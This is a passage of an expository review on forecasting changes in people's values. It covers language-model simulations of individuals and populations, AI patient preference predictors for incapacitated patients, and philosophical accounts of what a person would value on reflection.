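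The best predictors varied widely from student to student. One student's loneliness might depend mostly on their situation and another's on their mood. If changes in values are equally personal, a model that has learned from other people will often apply the wrong rule to Ada. A model that learns only from Ada needs many answers from her. If she answered one survey a year starting at age 20, she would be 76 when she gave her 57th answer.

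### Simulating someone from an interview

Language models may help overcome this shortage because they can combine general knowledge with what one person has told them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched the person's actual answers on about 69% of questions from the General Social Survey. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. The simulations are therefore often described as 85% as accurate as the people, which is the first figure divided by the second.

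The undivided figures matter more to a forecaster. Copying Ada's completed questionnaire would predict her answers two weeks later with about 81% accuracy, which is better than the simulation would do.

Later work suggests that detailed simulations also do poorly at predicting how a person differs from others. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people, across 19 studies, with simulations built from their own answers. The correlation between simulated and real answers averaged only about 0.2.

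A simulation could improve greatly on these results and still be unable to predict how a person's values will change. Suppose that it reproduces every answer Ada gives at 40. If it produces the same answers for her at 60, it is forecasting no change, so its skill against the no-change baseline is zero. To beat that baseline, it needs information about how she will differ from her present self. An interview might supply this, because she might mention an ambition, a doubt about her religion or a plan to emigrate, none of which appears in her ratings. But researchers can find out whether this helps only by waiting, or by using old interviews with people whose later values they know.

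Many tests do neither. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, hides one of a person's answers and has a model predict it from all their other answers in the survey. Closely related questions stay visible, which probably makes the task easier. The method is useful for filling gaps in a questionnaire, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the person gave the hidden answer at the same time as the others.

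*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) comes closer to forecasting, because its simulations use people's answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's answers from 2023 or later. It covers 6,276 members of the Dutch panel that also supplied the evidence on values over twelve years.

Even this design does not isolate change. The panel repeats its core questions and asks others only once. The simulations predict people's 2023 core answers from their earlier answers to one-off questions, and their one-off answers from earlier core answers. In both cases the model infers one opinion from different ones, which it could do well for someone whose views had not changed in a decade. The panel's data would allow a stricter test, in which the model is also given each person's earlier core answers and its 2023 predictions are compared with simply repeating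 those answers.

Another weakness of tests on past surveys is that a model's training data may show which way opinion moved during the period the model is supposed to forecast. Someone making a real forecast doesn't have that information. For a model trained in 2025, the data includes text about the pandemic, the inflation that followed and the elections of 2024.

### Choosing between two lives

A language model with no information about a particular person may still have a good deal of information about what people in general want from life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, an IZA discussion paper, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described a person's work, family, friendships, income and death, and the researchers varied details such as how long the person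 lived. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public, so it could not have learned those results from published work.

The model's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues show that this is mostly because the model is much more consistent than people are and usually picks the story that the majority prefers, not because it captures individual tastes. On average, about a fifth of people truly prefer the story that the majority rejects, and people choose as if at random about 30% of the time. The researchers estimate that the model identifies the majority's preference for 86% to 92% of the pairs.

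By their estimates, the model predicts choices better than some other methods and worse than others. The table shows correlations converted into the share of choices predicted correctly, which works because people chose each story about half the time.

| Basis of the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first | 68% |
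| What the majority truly prefers | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| What the person truly prefers | 85% |

The "no change" forecast in the fifth row beats the model, even though it relies on a single noisy answer. No method could get much beyond 85%, because the remaining errors come from people's inconsistency. Knowing the individual and not just the public could raise a forecaster's accuracy from 71% to as much as 85%.

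GPT-5.4 did not make that gain. The researchers gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, work and long life. Neither meaningfully improved the results. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict an unconscious patient's wishes from a few personal details. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that much of the text models learn from contains little information about its writer, so models may not learn how personal characteristics relate to preferences. They do not claim to have shown that a model can reveal what a specific individual prefers.

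### Working out that a preference has changed

A forecaster who knows what has happened to someone since their last survey should be able to revise the old answers. HorizonBench, for which Li and colleagues collected the fortnightly ratings described earlier, tests whether language models can do this. It has 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant, during which life events change some of their preferences. The user mentions the event but does not say at that point what has changed. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct, practical advice. When she later asks for help, the model has to choose which of five replies suits her best. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the five suits her old preference.

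Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Such low scores are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, four of them among the 25, had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. When the 25 models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong options.

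Language models can score higher than 52.8%. Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. Separately, three people read the earlier preference and the conversation about the event, then chose which of five preferences the user would have now. All three chose the intended preference on 42 of 60 questions.

| Model | 200-question sample | 42 questions on which people agreed |
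|---|---|---|
| The 25 models of the main test, on average | – | 29.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 76.2% |

The last figure comes from only 42 questions, so its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 87%. Two models of similar age also scored very differently. Forgetting does not seem to be the main difficulty. Neither newer model improved when Li and colleagues cut the history down to the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised the two models' scores by 22 and 11 points.

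Success on this test would not carry over easily to real people. A language model invented both the events and their effects, so the correct answer is whatever preference that model generated as plausible for the person. The three readers often agreed because they could follow the same logic. Real chief executives might disagree about Socratic discussion. Similarly, stressful events in Bardi and colleagues' Australian sample were associated with larger changes in values but did not predict their direction. A model that had learned to predict the plausible effect of every event might predict too much change. It would also be inferring a change that had already taken place, whereas someone forecasting Ada's values at 60 doesn't yet know what will happen to her.

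### Forecasting opinion in whole groups

Researchers can use national surveys to test language models on real changes over time, but only changes in averages. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) used questions from the General Social Survey, most of them closer to attitudes than to values. In one test, GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, used the 2010 results for 16 questions to predict the 2024 results. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about 30% less than the 9.2-point error from assuming no change. It predicted the direction of change correctly on 14 of the 15 questions where opinion moved.

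But the model's training data ran to September 2021, so it may have included most of what happened in those fourteen years. Ghenis therefore ran another test with GPT-4o, also an old model by now, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. Ghenis gave it the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations, which had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%. Assuming no change since 2021 would have produced an error half as large.

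Some of the fall may not be real. The survey moved towards online interviews after the pandemic, and people may answer sensitive questions differently without an interviewer. The 2024 survey also took place in a heated election year. But Ghenis notes that Gallup's separate polls show a similar softening, and support fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in every age group.

Both the language models and standard statistical methods were overconfident across Ghenis's tests. Intervals that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained only about 40% to 50%, so outcomes fell outside them about five times as often as expected.

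Ghenis argues that the long rise matters more than the recent fall, and that the useful question is what people would value if they had more wealth, better information and time to deliberate. That question is closer to one about reflective values, and researchers could not check the answer with a later survey.

A broad trend is also easier to get right than its timing. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares language models' estimates of how national cultures moved with World Values Survey results. For 83% to 92% of countries, depending on the model, the estimated direction was within 90 degrees of the real one, which a random guess would achieve half the time. However, nearly every country in the sample moved in the same general direction, so a model could score well by estimating that direction for all of them. The models were unreliable about when changes took place. They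 also showed movement in countries that had hardly changed, which resembles the mistake of applying an average age trend to everyone, including people who stay the same.

Giving a model a group's previous answers may help it avoid such mistakes. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains models on prompts that describe a group by country, age, gender, education and income, and include its response in the last survey. The natural baseline is to predict that the group will give the same response again.

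The most recent test of this kind shows how hard that baseline is to beat. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) includes 2,145 predictions of how particular groups would answer survey questions. The paper's model is built on an earlier one, and the surveys were carried out after that earlier model was released. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match the result.

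| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Giving every group the national figure | 5.06% |
| Statistical model | 4.96% |
| The specially trained language model | 4.58% |
| Assuming each group's last gap from the national figure persists | 4.05% |
| Leading general-purpose language models | 3.72–3.88% |

The specially trained model did worse than a rule that assumes the gaps persist, although it had beaten that rule on questions it had never seen. The leading general-purpose models did better than the rule, with a skill of 0.04 to 0.08, but some of them may be newer than the surveys and may have learned from reports of the results. Because each gap is measured from a national figure, the comparison seems to concern how groups differ within a country more than where the country is heading. About 85% of the predictions were for questions repeated from earlier surveys, where a group's old answer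 was already an excellent guide to its new one.

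## Predicting what patients will want

Doctors and families already have to act on predictions of what a patient would want. An unconscious woman with severe pneumonia can't say whether she wants a ventilator, and somebody has to decide within hours. She may have left an advance directive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines as instructions people leave for medical decisions in case they lose the capacity to make them. But most people never write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises.

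A surrogate, usually a close relative, then decides. Under the substituted-judgement standard, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody can tell what that is, the usual fallback is to choose what would be best for the patient.

Suppose Ada writes an advance directive at 50, predicting what she will want when she is old and ill. If at 75 she can no longer make her own medical decisions and the directive doesn't cover her illness, her daughter has to predict what Ada would choose.

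### Whether treatment preferences last

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that had asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. Twenty-four had usable figures, and in 17 of these, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people with more education, and wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one. Nine studies tracked health, but changes in health had no consistent relationship with changes in preferences.

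In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with a total of 5,711 seriously ill patients. The results were less reassuring, because in 10 of the studies at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference.

The two reviews disagree partly because they count change differently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if even one answer changed, and some studies asked patients as many as seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional assessment. Ordinary fluctuation could produce this pattern. If a patient has a fixed leaning and gives her usual yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, she has an 18% chance of appearing to change over two surveys and a 52% chance over seven. If most patients are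 like her, several answers collected over a year would be a better guide than a directive that records a single answer.

But some of the changes seem to have causes. In individual studies, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. Patients who felt hopeless shifted towards preferring quality of life over length of life. Age and gender did not predict who would change in any of the studies that checked.

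It is unclear whether writing a directive makes preferences more stable. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among people who had done some advance care planning, but people may plan because they have already made up their minds. The newer review includes two studies on this question. One found that patients with an existing plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die, and the other found no difference. Three randomised trials introduced planning between surveys, and none found that it significantly affected how many patients changed their preferences.

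### How accurately relatives predict

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients whether their relatives chose correctly, so they ask competent patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately ask each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies. The review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time.

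If 60% of patients would refuse a treatment, surrogates who are right 68% of the time have a skill of only 0.2 relative to always guessing "refuse". Patients' inconsistency also limits accuracy. If patients repeat their yes-or-no answers 80% of the time, even a surrogate who knew every patient's leaning could be right only about 89% of the time.

Surrogates do about as well when the scenario involves dementia or another cognitive impairment. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, the median agreement was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. This doesn't show that talking helps, because families who discuss these preferences may differ from other families in many other ways.

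Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, used a randomised trial to test whether directives help surrogates predict patients' wishes. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or older, each with a chosen surrogate, usually a spouse or child. The surrogates predicted which of four life-sustaining treatments the patient would want in nine illness scenarios. A control group did this without help. Surrogates in the other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed, about either specific scenarios or general values. In two of those groups, they also discussed the directive with the patient.

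None of this significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario. When the patient had no earlier directive, discussion did make people feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. So a family could leave such a conversation more confident but no more accurate. Smaller trials of longer discussions led by a trained facilitator have reported better understanding among surrogates, so how people hold the conversation may matter.

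### Adapting to illness

Healthy people often rate life with an illness or disability as worse than people who live with it do. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, non-disabled people tend to imagine that life with a disability would be miserable, but people with disabilities report being nearly as happy as everyone else.

Health economists measure such judgements with a method called the time trade-off. Suppose Ada, while healthy, would give up four of her last ten years to avoid paralysis. She considers six healthy years as good as ten with paralysis, so she values a year with paralysis at 0.6 of a healthy year. If she becomes paralysed and, some years later, would give up only one year in ten to be cured, that value has risen to 0.9. A directive she wrote while healthy would reflect the lower value, and she might have used it to refuse treatment that she would now want.

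*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* gives two reasons why healthy people misjudge life with a disability. They focus on what the disability would change and forget how much would stay the same, and they underestimate how far people adapt. Patients may also use rating scales differently, giving a 7 to a life they would once have given a 5, but research suggests that this is not the main explanation.

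The gap does not appear in every comparison. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients gave higher values than the public when they rated their own condition and the public imagined it, but the two groups gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions. With the time trade-off method, patients rated hypothetical conditions lower than the public did. Being ill with one disease may therefore do little to correct a person's expectations about another.

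People can adapt by learning something or by changing their standards. A paralysed man may discover that he can still do most of what he cared about, in which case his earlier refusal of treatment rested on a mistake. Or he may come to care about different things, in which case it is less obvious that he was wrong to refuse. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of this literature, describes both patients who adopt what they see as a more insightful idea of health and patients who learn to be happy with whatever they consider achievable.

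### Statistical and personalised predictors

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics to improve on relatives' guesses. For their Patient Preference Predictor, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and work out how the answers vary with characteristics such as age and gender. If 75% of people with an unconscious patient's characteristics would refuse a ventilator, the predictor would estimate a 75% chance that she would refuse. The surrogate and doctors would consider this estimate alongside whatever else they knew about her.

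In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend a personalised version that they first proposed in 2024. They would train a language model further on material from or about one person, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews, and then use it to predict what that person would want. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors.

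Two critics of the personalised predictor, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the first working predictor based on machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they and their colleagues used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6% on people whose answers the model had not seen.

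Predicting people's choices more accurately than their partners do is useful, since partners often have to decide. But if 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, the best model's skill against always predicting "yes" would be only about 0.16. The test also didn't show whether people would give the same answer years later, when they were ill.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, now an old OpenAI model, could predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy was only 53% after five choices and 64% after ten, and then levelled off. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers, so the results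 may not apply to real people.

The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The system suggests a treatment and shows which of the person's values support it, so some participants may have agreed because the explanation persuaded them.

Earp and colleagues also point to the interview-based simulations of Americans described earlier. They argue that a medical version would be much better than most surrogates if it reached about 85% accuracy. But the 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. The simulations' raw accuracy was 69%, which is the fairer comparison with the surrogates' 68%, although the two figures come from very different questions.

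### Objections about autonomy and population data

Suppose 80% of men like Ben would refuse dialysis, and his doctors stop treatment on that basis. Critics of the original predictor argue that this would fail to respect Ben, even if he would have refused, because the decision would not rest on his own values or reasons. L. A. Paul has a similar worry about people who use statistics to choose whether to have children.

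The personalised predictor is partly a reply to this objection, but Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that it doesn't respect autonomy either. They think a surrogate has to understand the patient's personal reasons, which takes a relationship with the patient. They also worry that a language model may instead give the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could point to evidence, such as an old email saying he would never want to live without being able to communicate, and his family could judge how much weight it deserves. They regard the bias towards common views as a technical problem that further training might solve.

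*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* questions whether ordinary writing contains the evidence needed to predict what a patient would want. A model may be able to find relevant passages if her messages discuss treatment, risk or religion. If they don't, it could learn to imitate her writing without learning whether she would want a ventilator.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, even an accurate prediction differs in kind from a wish that the patient has formed, thought about and authorised others to use. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that would avoid this objection, in which the predictor drafts an advance directive and the person corrects and approves it while still competent. This would help only people who used it before losing competence.

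Population data may also carry past unfairness into new decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on these records could predict a settled wish for treatment where the records reflect mistrust. The paper suggests that models based on a patient's own data would do much better, but patients with sparse records would benefit least.

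Surrogates seem fairly open to using preference predictors. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, 21 of whom supported using predictors. But they wanted surrogates to keep control of the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

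Researchers also disagree about what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have refused them. Their example is someone who refuses an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. But the usual test compares predictions with the choices people state, so a predictor that correctly disregarded the fear of needles would score lower.

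### Margo's earlier and later wishes

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, got to know Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing everything except comfort care if she developed dementia. In this scenario, she thought a worthwhile life required self-awareness, among other things. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

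Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests in having one's life as a whole go well by one's own standards. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains how he applies the distinction.

1. Margo still has critical interests, because her life as a whole can still go better or worse.
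2. She can no longer judge them, because she has no sense of her life as a whole.
3. Others should therefore judge them as she did when she was competent.
4. Critical interests matter more to a person's well-being than experiential ones.
5. So following the directive is better for Margo, even though she enjoys her days.

Dworkin also thinks following it respects her autonomy. He argues that respecting a choice doesn't depend on whether it makes the person better off, since people let a competent smoker smoke even though smoking harms him.

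The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat the pneumonia. As *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* explains, she thinks decisions should serve the patient's present interests. She doubts that dignity and privacy, which may matter a great deal to a competent person, affect the well-being of someone with severe dementia. Following an old directive could seriously harm such a patient. In her slides for *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people are poor at predicting what their lives with dementia would be like.

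A better forecast would help with that last problem. Suppose that before signing, Margo had learned from a perfectly reliable forecaster that she would be cheerful, enjoy her days and show no wish to die. If she would have refused to sign, the directive rested on a mistake, and even Dworkin would have reason to doubt that it expressed her considered view. If she would have signed anyway, because cheerfulness was never what she cared about, the forecast gives Dworkin no reason to change his view. Dresser's objection would also remain, since the person who would die of pneumonia is still enjoying her life.

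Dresser and Dworkin disagree about his fourth step, because she does not accept that standards Margo no longer holds, or even understands, can outweigh what Margo experiences now. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further and argues that respecting a person's autonomy requires honouring only the desires they still have. Richard Pettigrew's method of weighing past and future selves could express the dispute in numbers, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

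A predictor can't be neutral between the two sides. Earp and colleagues want theirs to identify the values a patient held when last autonomous, so doctors who followed a perfectly accurate version would withhold Margo's antibiotics. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that predicting someone's preferences about a future condition differs from predicting the preferences of the person who will be in it. Doctors who agreed with Dresser would instead need to predict how well Margo would tolerate the treatment and how much she would enjoy the months it gave her.

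## What a person would value on reflection

Earp and colleagues want a predictor to identify a patient's deeper values, which are close to her reflective values, or what she would value if she were better informed and thought more clearly. A claim about reflective values is conditional, so it can be true even if she never becomes better informed or thinks more clearly, just as it can be true that a glass would break if dropped even if no one ever drops it.

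Ada's reflective values at 40 could differ from her actual values at 60 because of something she never learns. For example, learning some fact about farming might make her care much more about animals, but she might never come across it. A forecaster predicting her future values has to guess which facts she will learn. For her reflective values, the forecaster has to decide which facts she would consider and how she would consider them, and then know how she would respond, even to facts she may never learn.

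Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. Because of cases like this, many philosophers who tie a person's good to their desires appeal to the desires the person would have if they knew more. They disagree about how much more the person would need to know, and about what else would have to change.

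### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires against facts and logic. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), a person taking the test draws on the science of their day, other facts supported by publicly available evidence, and the principles of logic, then pictures each relevant fact vividly and repeatedly. Brandt counted the desires that survive as rational, and defined the good as whatever it is rational to desire. He called the testing process cognitive psychotherapy and wanted it to be free of value judgements, so nobody may use praise, rewards or moral language to push the person in one direction.

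Suppose Ada dreads flying because she once overheard a story about a crash. If the dread disappears when she repeatedly pictures how rarely planes crash, it fails the test. If she still prefers quiet evenings to parties after picturing everything relevant about both, that preference passes. A wish to humiliate her rivals would also pass if no fact or logical point weakened it.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects to tying a person's good to the science of their day. A desire to smoke might have passed Brandt's test in 1920 and failed it in 1970, although smoking was equally harmful in both years. Restricting the test to current science would help a forecaster, however, because it limits the facts the person has to consider.

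Peter Railton's 1986 account has no such limit. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises it as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

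The informed Lonnie's role is to advise the actual Lonnie, not to be a model for him to copy. Someone who knows every street doesn't need a map, but would still want a lost friend to buy one. So a forecaster who asked only what Ada would want for herself if she knew everything would miss much of what she needs as she is.

### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claimed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Such people would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they would deliberate correctly. Deliberating correctly includes using their imagination, being free of depression and apathy, and trying to make their desires coherent and justified. If Smith is right, forecasters would not have to work out separately what each person would value on reflection.

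Smith counts differences in taste as differences in people's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) replies that this works only for preferences that people are willing to treat as tastes. Sobel borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. For Smith's convergence to occur, everyone would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share the same ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing well.

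Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have resolved disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came from shared religion, a shared moral vocabulary, faulty reasoning or the weak position of those who might have objected. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which facts and logic alone led radically different cultures to agree. Smith also held that nobody has any reason to act unless rational people converge. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because it implies that if they didn't converge, he would have no reason to avoid pain.

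In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that the original argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. We could say which of them had reasoned from bad premises only if we already knew what is desirable, which their reasoning was supposed to establish. Smith now hopes to derive shared moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. If he succeeds, a forecaster would know something about everyone's reflective values, but would know it from a philosophical argument rather than from observing how people's arguments end.

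### Comparing lives one has not lived

Railton's adviser needs to know what Ada's possible lives would be like. Suppose one is a musician's life in a large city, and another is life in a remote religious community whose members know no other way of living. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that no informed self could compare such lives properly. The writer Gwern summarizes the debate in *Against utilitarianism* and lays out the possibilities Sobel considers.

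| How the informed self learns about the lives | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| By learning facts about each life without living it | Facts may leave out what living it is like |
| By living each in turn and remembering the earlier ones | Memories of the city would change what life in the community is like |
| By living each in turn, forgetting it before the next, and recovering all the memories at the end | The judgements she made during different lives may conflict |

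The first difficulty is the one L. A. Paul raises about parenthood. The others would remain even if Ada could try out every life. Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the adviser's character. A review by Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between these lives means developing some sensibilities or stifling them, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves one's tastes unchanged. To appreciate either life fully, one has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so readily that it would have no character of its own from which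 to prefer one of them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to accounts that require complete information. One could ask instead what Ada would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

Other defenders question how much the adviser has to do. Anton Tupa argues that the adviser could assess a life accurately by knowing facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and using points to settle ties and circular rankings. The result might be accurate without being perfectly precise, and people expect no more than that when they rank flavours of ice cream. A reader commenting on Gwern's summary goes further and accepts that some lives are incomparable. If some well-informed versions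 of Ada recommend the city and others the community, perhaps neither life is better for her.

These replies should satisfy a forecaster who wants only a rough ranking of fairly similar lives. They help less with Rosati's example, because anyone who makes Campbell's comparisons has a character of their own, and a sympathetic judge might award the points differently from an obtuse one.

### Can the informed self speak for the actual one?

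Even if an adviser is possible, it might be too different from Ada for its wishes to count as hers. Rosati considers someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy that she may lack to grasp how much this hurts them, and that empathy may lead it to want her to stop. But she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want her to. Sobel suggests that a vastly improved self might even look at the actual person's life and wish them dead.

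Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include their ideals. If the blunt woman would like to be considerate, a more empathetic adviser's advice serves something she already cares about, so the change in her motives doesn't discredit that advice. The reply is weaker if she has no such wish.

Shemmer solves this by limiting what the adviser may want. The adviser can want her to have a desire only if she could rationally acquire it, which depends on what information the adviser could reliably convey to her. For example, the adviser might be able to convince her that her friends have started avoiding her, but not to make her feel what they feel. This limit makes reflective values easier to forecast, since researchers could give her the information and see what she then wants. But it also makes those values depend on what she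 can take in.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why improved desires should have any special authority. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Ada's desires make things good for her, rather than merely helping her detect what is good, it is unclear why her informed desires should do this better than her present ones. Lonnie's case suggests a partial answer. He wants milk because he wants to feel better, so information corrects a mistake by his own standards. If information changed what he wanted for its own sake, the authority of his new desires would need another defence.

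### When the order of the arguments decides the answer

Velleman argues against Brandt that people can picture the same facts in different ways, and that how they picture them can change what they want. Ada could learn about factory farming from a table of figures or from a film, and either could be accurate. Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly doesn't specify which words or images to use, so two people could both follow it correctly and end up wanting different things.

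The order in which someone hears the arguments can matter too. Suppose Ben starts at 0 on some question, and each argument he hears moves him halfway from his present position to the argument's. One argument is at +1 and the other at −1. If he hears the one at +1 first, he moves to +0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, he moves to −0.5 and then to +0.25. The order alone determines which side of the question he ends up on.

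Hearing both arguments again and again might seem to solve the problem. Whether it does depends on how Ben responds to repetition.

| How Ben reflects | Ends at, if +1 comes first | Ends at, if −1 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Hears each argument once | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Keeps hearing them in the same order, always moving halfway | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| As above, but ignores any argument more than 1.2 from his present view | +1 | −1 |
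| Keeps hearing them, moving halfway, then a third of the way, then a quarter, and so on | 0 | 0 |
| Averages his starting view and both arguments | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, repetition slightly enlarges the effect, because the latest argument always has the most influence. In the third row, Ben ends up on the side of the first argument he hears, because it moves him so far that he never listens to the other. If he moved halfway toward each argument's position and the arguments came in random order, he would never settle, and after a long time he would be equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1.

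Repeated exposure removes the effect only if Ben keeps listening and each hearing moves him less than the last. In the fourth row, the steps shrink at the rate that gives his starting view and every hearing equal weight, so this method is another way of taking the average in the last row.

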